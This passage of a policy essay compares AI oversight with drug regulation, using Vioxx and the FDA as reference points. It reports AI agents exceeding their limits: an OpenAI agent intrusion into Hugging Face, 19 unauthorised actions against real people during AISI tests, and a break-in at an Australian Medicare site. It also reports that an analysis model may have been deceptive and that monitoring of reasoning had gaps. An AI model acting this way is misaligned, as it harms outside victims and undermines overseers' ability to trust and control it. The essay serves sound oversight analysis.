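The investigators worked mostly from records OpenAI supplied. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions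 beyond what the report disclosed.

METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its findings, and its openness is to its credit. The lawyers who investigated Vioxx had a more obvious conflict, because Merck's directors had hired and paid them, but an investigator who needs an invitation also has a reason to be tactful.

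METR's investigation was independent of OpenAI's management, but the records were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had sometimes been deceptive.

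OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Readers therefore had two accounts of the same events by different people, both based on OpenAI's records.

### Easier to repeat, harder to demand

A government institute can repeat a model test for less than any drug agency could repeat a drug trial. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built as its hardest hacking test. In every run they completed, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the part of the network they were told to target. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

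Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. At the typical price, the runs cost about $2,000 in total. Those 12 runs are enough to show that its success rate under those conditions is probably at least 74%. By contrast, a placebo trial able to test Vioxx for a doubling of heart risk would have needed about 5,600 people for a year.

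Designing a good test takes much longer than running it. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A setup mistake by the institute also let the models start further inside the network than intended. More runs would have repeated the mistake, but it would not have affected another institute's test, because it was AISI's own error and separate from Irregular's.

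Tests can also endanger people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 AISI detected unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery counts 19 unauthorised actions and reports that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. A closed simulation protects outsiders better, but a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

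Drug agencies have much firmer rights to evidence than overseers of AI do. The FDA can withhold approval until a company supplies the data, and it can now order some trials after approval. Because companies must register experimental drugs before they test them on people, the agency also knows that trials exist. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reports that many AI developers disclose their testing inconsistently and that some may not document internal tests in detail. An overseer can't ask for an unfavourable result if it doesn't know that anyone ran the test.

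Limited access restricted AISI's and Apollo's work on Astra. AISI could not complete its tests of how well overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. In some long simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of an older model. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing after AISI and Irregular reported incidents involving its models. OpenAI could therefore change the terms on which outsiders check its work.

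A legal right to evidence doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be complete, as Merck showed when it delayed handing over its less favourable count of deaths. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. Still, the FDA had a list of these commitments and could check whether companies had met them.

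AI oversight has no equivalent of the patient records that let researchers study Vioxx without Merck's help. The developer of an AI model usually has the fullest record of what the model did, and any victim has the record of the damage. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, but the company owns both the monitoring system and the model.

The public learns of some failures because victims report them. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics website. An intrusion by hundreds of agents is hard for a victim to overlook, just as a rare illness is hard for a doctor to overlook, so it gets reported. If a new model made slightly more errors in ordinary business software, each error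 would look like any other bug, and probably nobody outside the developer would notice the increase.

Evidence about AI models also goes out of date faster than evidence about drugs. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so each trial could add to the evidence from earlier ones. Three months after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had a newer version for AISI to test. Carpenter and Ezell note that users and other companies can also modify a model after its release and change its risks. An overseer then has to decide which earlier results still apply.

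### Arguments for and against an FDA for AI

Supporters of AI licensing often cite the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell list a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop among the proposals for a system based on drug approval. Dunlop led European policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*, he and Stein discussed applying the idea to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on.

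One argument for licensing is that it makes companies produce evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute adds that large technology firms can treat fines as a normal cost of business, while a drug company can't sell anything without approval. The Vioxx case supports this argument, but only for evidence that the regulator requires. Merck ran the trials it needed for approval, but not one of heart risk, which the FDA had not required.

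Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, are more cautious. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a product based on the results. The two parts strengthen each other because a company that needs permission has a reason to test more carefully and to keep the regulator's trust for its next product. They don't rule out such a system for AI, but they doubt that the conditions for it exist yet.

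One condition is a clearly defined product, and an AI model that others can modify may not be one. Another is knowing what to look for. Drug reviewers can estimate the risk of liver damage because they have studied it for decades, whereas an AI model may cause a harm that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Vioxx is a partial exception to their contrast between drugs and AI, because its reviewers had a theory that pointed to heart attacks and familiar ways of counting them but still lacked the right trial.

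An AI model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A failed drug can usually stay on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model or use it inside the company. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A regulator that reviewed only products for sale would have had no reason to examine that model.

Opponents worry more about delay and arbitrary power. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued against pre-market approval in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July 2026 about the evaluation process set up by a White House executive order. It wrote that officials had held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them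 safe. It thought the order might have created an FDA for AI in practice.

Cato's complaint is fair. If officials won't say what is wrong, the developer can't fix it, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests were sound. But publishing a clear standard would solve only part of the problem. The drug agencies had a recognisable standard for withdrawing Vioxx, and they left the drug on sale because the available trials could not meet it.

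### New evidence or another reader

Some current measures to strengthen AI oversight let another expert read the developer's evidence, while others could produce evidence that the developer doesn't have or hasn't thought to collect. Only new evidence can lower $h$, the chance in the earlier model that shared evidence fails to show a risk.

The White House accord of September 2026 mostly adds people to review the evidence that AI developers supply. Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own rules or left out an unfavourable result, which would have been valuable in Merck's case. But an auditor who checked only that staff had followed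 procedure could approve badly designed tests.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers there will have less freedom to abandon them. The auditors' powers will determine what the audits add. Auditors who compare a company's conduct with its published safety plan are reviewing existing evidence. They would add new evidence if they could choose their own tests or inspect raw records that the company had not selected for them. A few firms may also end up auditing most of the industry, much as Irregular tested models for several competitors. One firm's mistake could then affect many audits.

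Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, could do more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to the idea in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. METR's visits suggest why continuous access would help. Its researchers found gaps in the first set of records by working with it, and then asked for more. Embedded evaluators could also look at research models before release and ask about tests that never appeared in a system card. But the companies offered this access voluntarily and could presumably narrow it, so the evaluators would need the freedom to publish findings the companies disliked.

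The EU has the strongest formal power of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model. Testing could give the Commission its own evidence without waiting for an invitation, rather than leaving it to review only what the developer supplied. Officials would still have to decide that a question was serious enough to test.
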